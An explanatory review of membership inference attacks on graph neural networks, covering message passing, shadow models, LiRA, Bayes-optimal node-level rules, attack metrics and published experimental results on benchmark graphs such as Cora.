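# Membership Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks: Nodes, Subgraphs and Whole Graphs

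## Graph neural networks and membership inference

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, meaning a set of objects and the connections among them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, retailers to recommend products, and researchers to study social networks. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a trained model to try to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Such attacks exist for many kinds of model, but graphs complicate them because a record can be one node, a group of connected nodes or the entire graph, and because the output for one node also depends on the nodes around it.

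### How a graph neural network works

A graph consists of nodes, which represent objects, and edges, which represent the connections between them. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describes it. In Cora, a small benchmark used in much of this research, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers, the 5,429 edges are citations between them, and each node's 1,433 features mark which words occur in the paper. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds.

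A GNN computes a vector for every node, the node embedding, and revises it over several rounds of what the field calls message passing. At the start, a node's embedding is simply its features. In each round the model combines the current embeddings of the node's neighbours into a single vector, the message, and then merges the message with the node's own embedding. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, give a basic version of the round, which for a node u with embedding hᵤ and message mᵤ comes to this:

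mᵤ = AGGREGATE(hᵥ for every neighbour v of u)

new hᵤ = σ(W₁hᵤ + W₂mᵤ)

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, adjusted in training and shared by all nodes, and σ is a simple non-linear function. As an example, suppose that every embedding is a single number, aggregation takes the average, both weights are 0.5 and σ changes nothing. A node with embedding 1 and two neighbours with embeddings 2 and 6 receives the message 4, and its new embedding is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. If the edge to the neighbour with embedding 6 is deleted, the message drops to 2 and the new embedding to 1.5, although the node itself has not changed. Much of what is peculiar about privacy in GNNs comes from this dependence on neighbours.

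The best-known designs differ mainly in the aggregation step. GraphSAGE averages the neighbours' embeddings, often using only a sample of them. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them up, the graph convolutional network (GCN) adds them after scaling each one according to how many edges the two nodes have, and the graph attention network (GAT) learns a weight for each edge. After two rounds, a node's embedding depends on everything within two steps of it, and most node classifiers in this literature use two rounds.

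A query about a node therefore normally includes the node's neighborhood. He, Wen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Node-Level Membership Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* that an attacker can also submit the node's features alone, with an edge from the node to itself. The same model can thus give two different predictions for the same node.

Node classification typically uses one large graph and labels its nodes, for instance with the subject area of each paper in Cora. A final layer turns each node embedding into a posterior, a vector with one probability per class. Training adjusts the weights to make the posteriors of the training nodes match their known labels.

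Graph classification uses many separate graphs, each with a single label, such as molecules marked toxic or harmless. To classify a graph, the model first combines its node embeddings into one vector, the graph embedding, in a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages the node embeddings entry by entry, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each entry. Hierarchical methods merge nodes into clusters and clusters into larger clusters until one vector remains. Since a graph of several hundred nodes becomes a single short vector, data owners tend to regard the result as sanitised. Zhang and colleagues mention owners who upload graph embeddings to Google's Embedding Projector, an online tool for visualising vectors.

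Node classifiers also have two training regimes. In the transductive regime, the model trains on the whole graph, including the test nodes and their edges but not the test nodes' labels. In the inductive regime, the owner trains the model on a smaller graph of the training nodes and the edges among them, then applies it to nodes that were not in that graph.

Whether node membership is a meaningful question depends on the training regime. In the transductive regime, every node the model can classify was in the training graph, so there are no non-members to tell apart from members. He et al. call attacks on such models trivial for this reason, and Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, call node membership in this setting ill-defined. An attacker might still want to know which nodes carried labels, but that is a narrower question than whether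 a node was in the data. Edge membership remains a meaningful question, since someone can know every node in a graph without knowing which ones are linked. The problem hardly arises for graph classifiers, because a whole graph, such as a molecule, can be either in the training set or outside it.

### Membership, and why it can be sensitive

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought membership inference to machine learning in its present form. The attacker has a record, can query a model, and tries to determine whether the record was in the model's training set.

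Membership inference differs from learning something about a whole population. If a model trained on patients shows that a visible trait is associated with a genetic disease, anyone can apply that finding to anyone, including people whose data the model's owner never had. No useful model can avoid this. Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. The distinction matters more for attacks that recover a graph's contents from its embedding than for tables of patient data.

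Researchers usually state the problem as a game, and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) gives a standard version. A challenger draws a training set from some population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. The result decides whether the attacker receives a random record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population. The attacker may query the model and draw more data from the population, and must then say which kind of record it is. The coin makes members and non-members equally likely, a convention that considerably affects how impressive an attack looks.

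Membership can reveal sensitive information even to an attacker who already has the record, because the owner may have chosen the training data by a sensitive trait. Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, imagine a researcher who trains a GNN on the social connections among people infected with COVID-19. Even if the features don't mention illness, anyone who can tell which nodes were in the training graph can tell who was infected. Yıldırım and Khosla describe a social network that trains a classifier on users it has privately flagged as likely to need mental-health support. They also show that non-membership can be sensitive, with the example of a company that trains a model on staff it has shortlisted for executive posts. Anyone who learns that an employee is a non-member can infer that the employee was not shortlisted.

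An attacker could plausibly have this background knowledge in such cases. Khosla (2026) notes in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* that a population's contact network may be partly public while who was selected for a study stays private.

With whole graphs, the interest at stake is more often commercial. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2025) considers a drug company that wants to publish a model for predicting molecular properties but has spent heavily on the compounds used to train it. A rival with a candidate structure could use the published model to check whether the company had already worked on that compound. All of these scenarios are hypothetical illustrations of what could go wrong, not reports of actual breaches.

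### Shadow models

The attacker has no examples known to be members or non-members of the training set of the target model, the model under attack. Shokri and colleagues solved this by having the attacker train imitations of the target, which they called shadow models. The attacker chooses the training data of each shadow model and so knows its members.

1. The attacker gathers data that resembles the target's training data. Shokri and colleagues tried noisy copies of real records, records built from population statistics, and even synthetic records that they found by searching for inputs the target classified with high confidence.
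2. The attacker trains a shadow model on one part of this data and holds the rest back, then repeats this with other splits to obtain more shadow models. Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100, depending on the data set.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with the records it trained on and with an equal number that it did not, and labels the resulting posteriors "in" or "out".
4. These labelled posteriors become the training data for an attack model, an ordinary classifier whose two classes are "in" and "out". Shokri and colleagues trained one for each class of the target.
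5. The attacker queries the target model with the record of interest and passes the posterior to the attack model, which returns the verdict.

The method works to the extent that models behave differently on their training data. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples better than new ones and predicts them more confidently. The attack of Shokri and colleagues reached a median accuracy of 94% against models that Google's cloud service had trained on shopping records and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the other models they attacked were very weak, though. Their network for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, classified only a fifth of new images correctly, and such a large gap between training and test accuracy makes the attack easy.

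The procedure needs little change for graphs. For node membership, He and colleagues split the nodes of a shadow graph into two sets, keep only the edges inside each set, and train the shadow GNN on one of them. Their simplest attack models use only the two largest entries of the posterior. Olatunji and colleagues train the shadow model to reproduce the target's posteriors. They report that training it on the true labels instead makes no significant difference, and this avoids querying the target for those posteriors. For graph classifiers, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Membership Inference Attacks to GNN for Graph Classification*, split a collection of whole graphs in the same way. They also test an attack that needs less computation because it has no attack model. It classifies a graph as a member if the target's confidence on that graph exceeds a threshold.

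A single threshold for all records ignores how hard each one is to classify. Any competent model will classify an easy record with confidence whether or not it was in the training data, while even middling confidence on an odd record may suggest membership. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues therefore calibrates each record separately. The attacker trains many shadow models with the record and many without it, fits a normal distribution to the scores from each group, and checks which distribution better explains the target model's score. This takes a lot of computation. Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained 256 shadow models for each configuration they tested, with each record in the training data of exactly 128.

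### What the attacker can reach

Attacks also differ in how much of the model the attacker can access. With output access, the attacker sees only posteriors or predicted labels, as a customer of an online prediction service would. With embedding access, the attacker also sees the vectors computed inside the model for nodes or whole graphs. This happens when an owner shares embeddings, or when a device computes the embedding locally and a remote server does the rest. With parameter access, the attacker has the model's weights, like anyone who downloads a published model, and can compute gradients, which measure how training on a given record would change each weight.

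Papers do not use the terms for these situations consistently. "Black-box" generally refers to output access, and Wu and colleagues specify that their black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor any internal representation. Zhang and colleagues also call their attacker black-box, but they mean that it cannot access the weights of the model that produced the graph embedding, although it has the embedding itself.

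The term "white-box" is used even less consistently. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) uses it for access to node embeddings, while Krüger and colleagues use it for access to the model's weights. *Subgraph Structure Membership Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2024) uses it to cover both gradients and node embeddings. Two "white-box" results may therefore involve attackers with very different access, and comparing them means little without checking what each attacker had.

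### Four questions about a graph

An attacker can use a GNN to try to answer at least four different questions, and the papers that study them tend to use the same membership terms for all of them.

| Question | What the attacker starts with | What "yes" means | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node membership | One node's features, perhaps with its neighbourhood | The node was in the training graph | He and colleagues; Olatunji and colleagues |
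| Graph membership | One whole graph | The graph was in the training set of a graph classifier | Wu and colleagues |
| Subgraph containment | A graph embedding and a candidate subgraph | The subgraph is part of the graph behind that embedding | Zhang and colleagues |
| Structure membership | A set of known nodes | The nodes form a clique or a path in the training graph | Wang and Wang |

A clique is a set of nodes that all have edges to one another, and a path here is a chain of edges that visits each node in the set once. Wang and Wang study transductive models. Their attacker knows that the nodes were in the graph and wants to know how they connect, which is consistent with what transductive training allows.

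Zhang and colleagues define subgraph containment without reference to the training set. Their attacker might, for example, use a molecule's embedding to check whether the molecule contains a particular chemical structure. The answer doesn't depend on whether the model trained on that molecule. The other three questions all concern the training data.

### Scoring an attack

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of members that the attacker correctly labels as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Precision is the share of records labeled as members that really are members. Most attacks score each record and label those above a threshold as members, so an attacker can lower the threshold to identify more members, but this also mislabels more non-members.

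The area under the curve (AUC) summarises that trade-off in one number, the area under the plot of TPR against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Khosla reports membership advantage, which is TPR minus FPR at the threshold where the difference is largest. An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of zero.

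The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It needs more caution than it usually gets, because an attack can get a fairly high score without using the model at all. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of members and non-members, and an attack labels every example a member. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. Wu and colleagues summarise their graph-membership results as F1 scores of over 0.7 in most cases. On a balanced test set, a score of 0.7 would be only slightly higher than the score from labelling every example a member.

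Carlini and colleagues object to averages for another reason, which they illustrate by comparing two attacks. One determines membership with certainty for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous to anyone.

Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that labels a record as a member if an image classifier has low error on it. The attack was 60% accurate on balanced data, but among the 1% of records with the lowest error, where it was most confident, only 48% were members. Its above-chance accuracy came entirely from recognising non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low fixed FPR, such as 0.1%. This measures the share of members the attack identifies while wrongly labelling at most one non-member in a thousand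 as a member. At that FPR, the simple attack identified no members.

A low false positive rate matters more when members are rare, as they normally are. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidates, 1,000 of which were in the training data. An attack with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 correctly flags 800 members, but it also flags 19,800 of the 99,000 non-members, so fewer than 4% of the candidates it flags are members. An attack with a TPR of 0.1 and an FPR of 0.001 flags 100 members but only 99 non-members, so about half of the candidates it flags are members.

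On a balanced test set the ranking would be reversed. The broad attack would score 80% accuracy and an F1 of 0.8, and the cautious one 55% and 0.18, which is far below the 0.667 of accusing everybody. The general formula, which Jebreel and colleagues use, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the base rate, the share of candidates who are members.

Jebreel and colleagues measured this effect on LiRA, the strongest attack available, using image classifiers trained with standard measures against overfitting. They chose a threshold meant to allow one false accusation in 100,000. When they set it with the target's own data, as most earlier evaluations had done, every accusation was right whatever the base rate. A real attacker has to set the threshold from shadow models. When they did the same for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-category relative of CIFAR-100,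 precision averaged about 91% at a base rate of 10% and about 67% at a base rate of 1%, with wide variation between targets. For models that had also started from weights pretrained on a larger image collection, it was about 71% at a base rate of 10%.

These figures are for images and do not carry over directly to graphs, but the arithmetic does. In both cases, the base rate depends on the attacker's situation, not on the model. Someone who already suspects that a named person attended a particular clinic starts with a probability well above 1%, so even a mediocre signal may be enough to settle the question.

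Differential privacy is the standard formal protection against all such attacks. *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a property of a randomised procedure K: for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs, Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]. When ε is small, the presence of any single record barely changes what the procedure is likely to produce. This protection requires random noise, which tends to reduce accuracy. On a graph, the strength of the guarantee also depends on whether "one record" means an edge, a node or a whole graph.

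## What theory predicts for connected data

The theory of membership inference on graphs extends earlier theory for independent records, such as images and rows of tables. A classifier can label one photograph without information about any other, and it has a single loss on each. The loss measures how badly the model does on a record. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class, so it is near 0 for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the weights to make the total loss on the training data small.

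### One record, one loss

The Bayes-optimal attacker computes the exact probability that a record was a member, given the model and everything else the attacker knows. No other attack makes fewer mistakes on average. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derives this attack for independent records.

They assume that each record enters the training set with the same probability λ, whatever happens to the others. They also assume that training has some randomness, and that the chance of its ending at a particular set of weights is proportional to

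exp(−(1/T) × total loss of those weights on the training records)

T is a temperature that sets how random training is. As T approaches 0, training always finds the best-fitting weights. A small T roughly describes stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, when the trainer averages the weights over many steps. (The method adjusts the weights repeatedly, using a few records at a time.)

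Now compare two training sets that differ only in the record under suspicion. Under the formula, the larger set multiplies the chance of the final weights by one extra factor, exp(−ℓ/T), where ℓ is the model's loss on that record. The terms for all the other records cancel. What remains is a normalising constant, which Sablayrolles and colleagues write as a typical loss τ, the loss the record tends to have under models trained without it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of membership as the average, over everything the attacker does not know about the other records, of

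logistic((τ − ℓ)/T + log(λ/(1 − λ)))

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds into a probability. Take T = 1, λ = 0.5 and a record on which the target model has a loss of 0.5. If models that never trained on the record typically have a loss of 2 on it, the probability of membership is logistic(1.5), or 0.82. If they typically have a loss of 0.5, the record is simply easy, and the probability stays at 0.5. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the same evidence that gave 0.82 gives 0.04.

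The target model's weights enter this formula only through the loss ℓ. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that an attacker with the weights can do no better than one who sees the loss, and they suggested that this might explain why nobody had yet reported a white-box attack that beat the best black-box ones. Their black-box attacker sees the model's outputs and knows the record's correct label. The attacker also needs τ, which nobody can compute exactly. The crudest approximation uses the same τ for every record, which gives the simple threshold attack of the previous section. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, derived much the same constant threshold from hypothesis-testing theory, also under simplifying assumptions. LiRA calibrates its test for each record, which in effect gives each record its own τ.

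The Bayesian framework also implies that if training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, the probability an attacker assigns to membership cannot exceed λ + ε/4. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.5025, which is close to perfect protection. With ε = 2, the limit is 1, so this bound no longer rules anything out.

### Whether the weights reveal more than the loss

The claim that the loss suffices rests on the exponential formula's assumption that training is equally likely to end at any two sets of weights with the same total loss. Stochastic gradient descent doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it starts from a particular point, takes a limited number of steps, and has random noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. A record can therefore affect where training stops in ways that its own final loss does not capture.

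Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the earlier claim does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, where the optimal attack does require the parameters. Their theory led to a new attack, the Inverse Hessian Attack. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the trained model. An attacker who has only posteriors cannot compute it. Suri and colleagues are cautious about the practical benefit, writing that auditors and adversaries "may be able to benefit from access to model parameters".

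Later experiments on image classifiers suggest that the benefit of having the weights can be large. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) adjusts random noise until it produces nearly the same internal activations in the target model as the record in question, then gives this synthetic image to an existing attack in place of the record. This raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88, with most of the improvement in attacks that use gradients. The comparison does not isolate the value of the weights, because some of the attacks it improved on already had them. But it shows that older white-box attacks missed a good deal, so their failure to beat black-box attacks in 2019 is weak evidence that the weights add no information.

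*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still holds the older view that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the optimal strategy rests mainly on the loss. Suri and colleagues' argument against this view seems stronger, since almost everyone trains with some form of stochastic gradient descent. The dispute matters a great deal for an owner who publishes the model, but hardly matters for a model behind a prediction service, because customers never get the weights.

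### A node has several losses

Both sides of that argument depend on each record having a single loss, but a node in a GNN has more than one, as a small example shows.

Suppose a GNN has one layer, which replaces each node's feature with the average of its own feature and its neighbours'. Node b has feature 0 and two neighbours, a with feature 1 and c with feature 5. The owner's training graph contained a, b and the edge between them, but not c. An attacker who queries b with only a gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, while one who includes both neighbours gets (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2.

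To turn these outputs into losses, suppose there are two classes, the model gives class 1 the probability logistic(output), and b belongs to class 0. The loss on b is then 0.97 with a as its only neighbour and 2.13 with both neighbours. If the attacker submits b without neighbours, the output is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The same model therefore gives the same node three different losses, all of them correct, depending on which neighbours are included.

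The value that matches training is 0.97. But to identify it, the attacker has to know that a was in the training graph and c was not, which is the same kind of fact the attacker is trying to learn about b.

The output for node a is 0.5 when node b is present and 1 when b is absent, so b's presence during training changed what the model had to fit for a. The model's loss on a can therefore provide evidence about b.

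### The optimal rule for nodes

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayes-optimal rule to nodes and adapts the membership game to graphs. The challenger takes a large fixed graph, samples some of its nodes, keeps only the edges among them, and trains a GNN on the result. The attacker receives the entire large graph, with all its features, labels and edges, but isn't told which nodes the challenger sampled. It may query the model without limit on any graph, and may also know the architecture and training procedure.

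This is a generous assumption about the attacker. Lassila and colleagues argue that it suits an owner auditing a model against the worst case. They consider only inductive training.

For a GNN with L layers, adding or removing a node changes the outputs only of nodes within L steps of it. The optimal rule accordingly replaces the single loss with a sum. For a target node v,

S = loss on v + the sum, over training nodes u within L steps of v, of (loss on u with v present − loss on u with v removed)

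The model computes every loss here on the training graph, with non-members and their edges deleted. The probability of membership is then the average, over the possible memberships of all the other nodes, of

logistic(−S − log(average of e⁻ˢ over models trained on comparable data) + log(λ/(1 − λ)))

The middle term does the job that τ did before, and Lassila and colleagues fold the temperature into the loss.

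In the example, let a and c both belong to class 1, and let b be the only neighbour of each. If the attacker assumes a was a member and c was not, the loss on b is 0.97. The loss on a is 0.47 with b present and 0.31 without it, a difference of 0.16, so S is 1.13. If the attacker assumes c was a member too, the loss on b becomes 2.13 and c adds a difference of 0.07, so S is 2.36. Suppose S is typically 1.5 for comparable models in the first case and 2.5 in the second. With λ = 0.5, the probability that b was a member is logistic(0.37) = 0.59 in the first case and logistic(0.14) = 0.53 in the second. An attacker who thinks the two cases are equally likely gets 0.56.

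Olatunji et al. and He et al. had left open whether an attacker should submit a node alone or with its neighbourhood. Under the optimal rule, the attacker submits the node with the neighbours that were probably members, and also compares how well the model performs on the neighbours with and without the target. If the graph has no edges, the sum over neighbours disappears and the rule reduces to that of Sablayrolles et al.

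### What the rule costs and how well it works

Nobody can compute the rule exactly, because it averages over every possible pattern of membership and, for each pattern, over every model that training might have produced. Lassila and colleagues approximate both averages in their G-BASE attack.

Three methods draw a limited number of membership patterns. The simplest treats every other node as a member with probability λ, regardless of the model. The second attacks each node on its features alone and draws patterns using the resulting probabilities. The third, which is slower, proposes changes to a pattern and accepts or rejects them according to how well the new pattern explains the target model.

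Lassila and colleagues use shadow models. A faithful calculation would need a new set for every combination of target node and membership pattern. With 1,000 targets, 8 patterns and 8 shadow models per combination, that comes to 64,000 trained models. They instead train one set of 8 and reuse it for every combination. The attack still has to evaluate the target model and the shadow models again for each sampled pattern.

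Lassila and colleagues also tested a version without the graph, called BASE, which scores each node using one query to the target model and one to each shadow model. The score is in effect the target model's confidence in the correct class divided by the shadow models' average confidence in it. They proved that, for one setting, BASE ranks records in the same order as RMIA, an attack that Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri published in 2024 and that needs many more queries.

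The experiments covered six graphs and three kinds of two-layer GNN. The table gives the percentage of members that each attack identified when it misclassified 1% of non-members as members. Random guessing would identify 1%. The classifier attacks come from earlier work on nodes, and Lassila and colleagues strengthened them with additional shadow models. For G-BASE with 8 shadow models, the table shows the better result from two ways of sampling memberships.

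| Graph and model | Classifier attack, 8 shadow models | LiRA, 8 | G-BASE, 8 | LiRA, 128 | G-BASE, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (GCN) | 3 | 8 | 16 | 36 | 19 |
| Citeseer (GAT) | 5 | 16 | 20 | 48 | 26 |
| Pubmed (GraphSAGE) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Flickr (GCN) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Amazon-Photo (GAT) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Github (GraphSAGE) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The earlier attacks do no better than guessing on most of the larger graphs. Conclusions drawn from Cora and Citeseer should therefore be treated with caution, because these graphs have only about 3,000 nodes each and every method looks much stronger on them.

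Using information about the neighbourhood helps the attack on some graphs and hurts it on others. On Pubmed with 8 shadow models, the AUC rises from 0.57 for BASE to 0.63 for G-BASE, but on Cora it falls from 0.81 to 0.77. More information could not make an exact calculation perform worse, so the loss on Cora must come from the approximations, presumably from bad guesses about which neighbours were members.

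With 128 shadow models, LiRA beats the theoretically motivated attack, G-BASE, by a wide margin on Cora and Citeseer. On Cora, LiRA identified 20% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while G-BASE identified 9%. Lassila and colleagues attribute LiRA's uneven results to its assumption that scores follow a normal distribution, which suits some data and models better than others. They regard attacks with so many shadow models as proofs of concept, because training that many is often infeasible on large real data sets. That is a fair objection for a large network, but 128 small models are fairly easy to train on a graph the size of Cora.

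Lassila and colleagues considered only target models whose training accuracy exceeded their test accuracy by at least 8 percentage points, because models with smaller gaps are hard to attack and so are of little use for comparing attacks. Models that generalise well should therefore leak less than the table suggests. However, all of these attacks are approximations, and a better one might find more leakage.

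The attacks' success also depends on what the attacker knows about the target. In another test on Cora, where the shadow models had a different architecture, a different training method and a larger share of the nodes than the target, every attack lost at least 10 points of AUC, and LiRA lost 20. Choosing a threshold without knowing which nodes were members was less of a problem. Lassila and colleagues treated ten shadow models as practice targets and averaged the thresholds that gave an FPR of at most 1% on them. With the averaged threshold, the FPR on the real targets was also close to 1%.

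### When some nodes are likelier members than others

Lassila and colleagues' rule uses a single λ for all nodes. It also assumes that, before the attacker looks at the model, the memberships of other nodes carry no information about the target's. This is reasonable if the owner picks nodes at random, but people often collect networks by following connections. In snowball sampling, a collector starts from one node, adds some of its neighbours, then some of theirs, and so on until the sample is big enough. A node with many neighbours is more likely to end up in such a sample than a node with one, and a node whose neighbours are all members is probably a member too. An attacker can know this without querying the model.

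Yıldırım and Khosla build a definition of privacy around this problem, which they call Bayesian Membership Privacy. They treat the sampling and the training as one procedure, and they assume that the attacker knows the graph, the features, the labels and how the procedure works, but not which nodes it selected. Each node i has its own prior probability of selection. After the attacker sees the output,

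odds that i was a member = prior odds for i × (likelihood of the output if i was in / likelihood if i was out)

A procedure satisfies the definition with parameters ε_L and ε_R if these odds stay between e^(−ε_L) and e^(ε_R) for every node and every possible output. The definition has two parameters because learning that someone was in the data may be far more harmful than learning that someone was not. An owner who worries only about people learning who was in the data can set ε_L to infinity.

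How sure an attacker can be that a node was a member depends on the node's prior probability of membership as well as the likelihood ratio. Suppose the model's output is 100 times more likely if a node was a member than if it was not. The attacker is then 99% sure that the node was a member if its prior was 50%, but only about 50% sure if its prior was 1%.

Sampling can also leak information that no training method can remove. If a node has a prior of 90%, its odds are 9 to 1 before training starts, so ε_R is at least log 9, or about 2.2. This holds even if the training procedure ignores its data and publishes random noise. The parameters also limit how accurate any attack can be. If both equal 1, any attacker is wrong about each node at least 27% of the time.

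To estimate the parameters for real GNNs, Yıldırım and Khosla trained 1,000 shadow models for each configuration on Cora and Citeseer. They set each node's prior to the fraction of the 1,000 training sets that contained it. They then ran a LiRA-style attack that multiplies its likelihood ratio by the prior odds, and inferred the parameters from the attack's error rates.

For a GCN trained on a quarter of Cora with snowball sampling, the median estimate of ε_R was 6.1. The corresponding parameter for the likelihood ratio without priors was about 11. It was higher because the nodes with the largest likelihood ratios tended to be ones the sampling rarely selected. An ε_R of 6.1 is still very weak protection, since it allows an attacker to reach odds of roughly 450 to 1 on the most exposed node's membership. Both estimates depend on the attack used, and a better attack could raise them.

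In these experiments, snowball sampling made Cora less private than random sampling did, and Citeseer slightly more private. The share of nodes in the training set, and whether the owner added noise to the model's last layer, affected the results more than the sampling method did. Two small citation networks are too few to support a general rule.

For independent records, a successful attack gives a lower bound on the ε of any differential privacy guarantee the training could satisfy. Yıldırım and Khosla point out that nobody has established this link for GNNs, because members and non-members in a graph need not be statistically interchangeable. Khosla examines this lack of interchangeability directly in experiments with single nodes.

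### Whole graphs as independent records

A graph classifier trained on separate graphs, such as molecules, avoids most of these difficulties. Atoms within a molecule exchange messages, but no edge connects one molecule to another. Once the weights are fixed, the classifier's output for a molecule therefore does not depend on which other molecules were in the training set. A molecule that the attacker submits unaltered has one posterior and one loss. The optimal rule no longer includes a sum over neighbours, so it is the formula for images with a graph in place of the image. Attacks such as LiRA and BASE should apply without modification, and the dispute over whether the weights reveal more than the loss should also arise here.

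The argument fails when graphs treated as separate are closely related. Drug companies make many compounds by small changes to a common core, so a training set may contain dozens of close relatives of a molecule that is not in it. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.4 on that molecule because it trained on the relatives. An attacker whose shadow models did not train on them might find a typical loss of 1.5, and with T = 1 and λ = 0.5 would put the probability of membership at 0.75. If the shadow models had trained on similar relatives, the typical loss would also be about 0.4, and the probability would stay at about 0.5. The first attacker is wrong about the molecule but has correctly detected that the company worked on this family of compounds, which may be all a rival wants to know.

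Near-duplicates also undermine the assumption that each record enters the training set independently. If a company includes a series of compounds either whole or not at all, evidence about whether one compound is in the training set is also evidence about the rest, much as with neighbouring nodes. The same problem arises when someone cuts a collection of graphs out of one large network, because two of the graphs may share nodes.

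### Questions the theory does not cover

Every formula above concerns whether a record influenced the weights during training. Whether a graph contains a given subgraph does not depend on the training data, so the weights are the same either way. The attacker has to compare the embedding of a graph that contains the subgraph with the embeddings of graphs that don't, and this comparison uses neither the typical loss τ nor the prior λ.

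Defenses against membership inference may not prevent graph reconstruction. Suppose a GNN were trained under differential privacy so strict that its weights carried no information about the training data. The optimal membership attack would then return only the prior probability of membership for every record. However, the model's embedding of a new graph would still depend on that graph's nodes and edges, so an attacker who held the embedding might recover part of the graph. The same would be true of an untrained GNN with random weights.

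Structure membership, the question about cliques and paths, does concern the training data, but the rule for nodes cannot be used to infer it either. This is because the attacker in Lassila and colleagues' game already knows every edge of the large graph and only has to infer which nodes the challenger sampled.

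## Experiments on single nodes

In a typical experiment, researchers divide a benchmark graph into training and test nodes, train a small GNN on the training nodes and the edges among them, and measure how often an attack correctly identifies which group a node belongs to. Experiments since 2020 have shown that these attacks often work, but researchers agree much less about why. Some think GNNs leak membership because they overfit, as image classifiers do, while others think the graph itself causes the leak.

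### Embeddings, posteriors and bare labels

Duddu and colleagues trained GraphSAGE models on 140 papers from Cora, 120 from Citeseer and 60 from Pubmed, which are all citation graphs, and attacked the models' posteriors in two ways. The simpler attack labels a node as a member if its highest class probability exceeds a threshold. It was right 78% of the time on Cora, 64% on Citeseer and 61% on Pubmed, where guessing would give 50%. The other attack used a shadow model and did worse, at 62%, 61% and 56%. They had data for only one shadow model and think that more might help. The comparison also favours the threshold attack, because its attacker tries a range of thresholds and keeps the most suitable one, which would be hard to identify without any known members.

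Their attack on node embeddings needs almost no labelled data. One network compresses each embedding to a single number, and another tries to rebuild the embedding from that number. A clustering algorithm then sorts the numbers into two groups, and the attacker uses a few known members and non-members to identify which group contains the members. Across four GNN designs, this beat guessing by 20 to 36 percentage points on Pubmed, 7 to 17 on Citeseer and 4 to 7 on Cora. Pubmed was the hardest graph to attack through posteriors and the easiest through embeddings, so an embedding is not just a richer version of the posterior. The clustering finds the most prominent division among the embeddings, which on Pubmed presumably happened to match membership.

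*Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks* (Conti, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees only the predicted class of a node, but knows the node's features, true class and direct neighbours. The attacker overwrites part of the features with extreme values, deletes the edges to the neighbours one at a time, and records after each change whether the prediction is still correct. If the model was trained on the node, its prediction should stay correct through more of these changes. An attack model, trained on a shadow GNN, uses these records, the node's class and its number of neighbours to predict whether the node was in the training set.

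Conti and colleagues tested the label-only attack on models with little overfitting, using four citation graphs and four GNN designs. It was right 56% to 61% of the time, and at a false positive rate of 1% it identified 3% to 7% of the members. They also reran older attacks, which use posteriors, against the same models. On Pubmed with a GCN, the older attacks were right about 51% of the time, compared with 60% for the label-only attack. On a version of Cora, the best of the older attacks did better than the label-only attack, at 69% compared with 61%.

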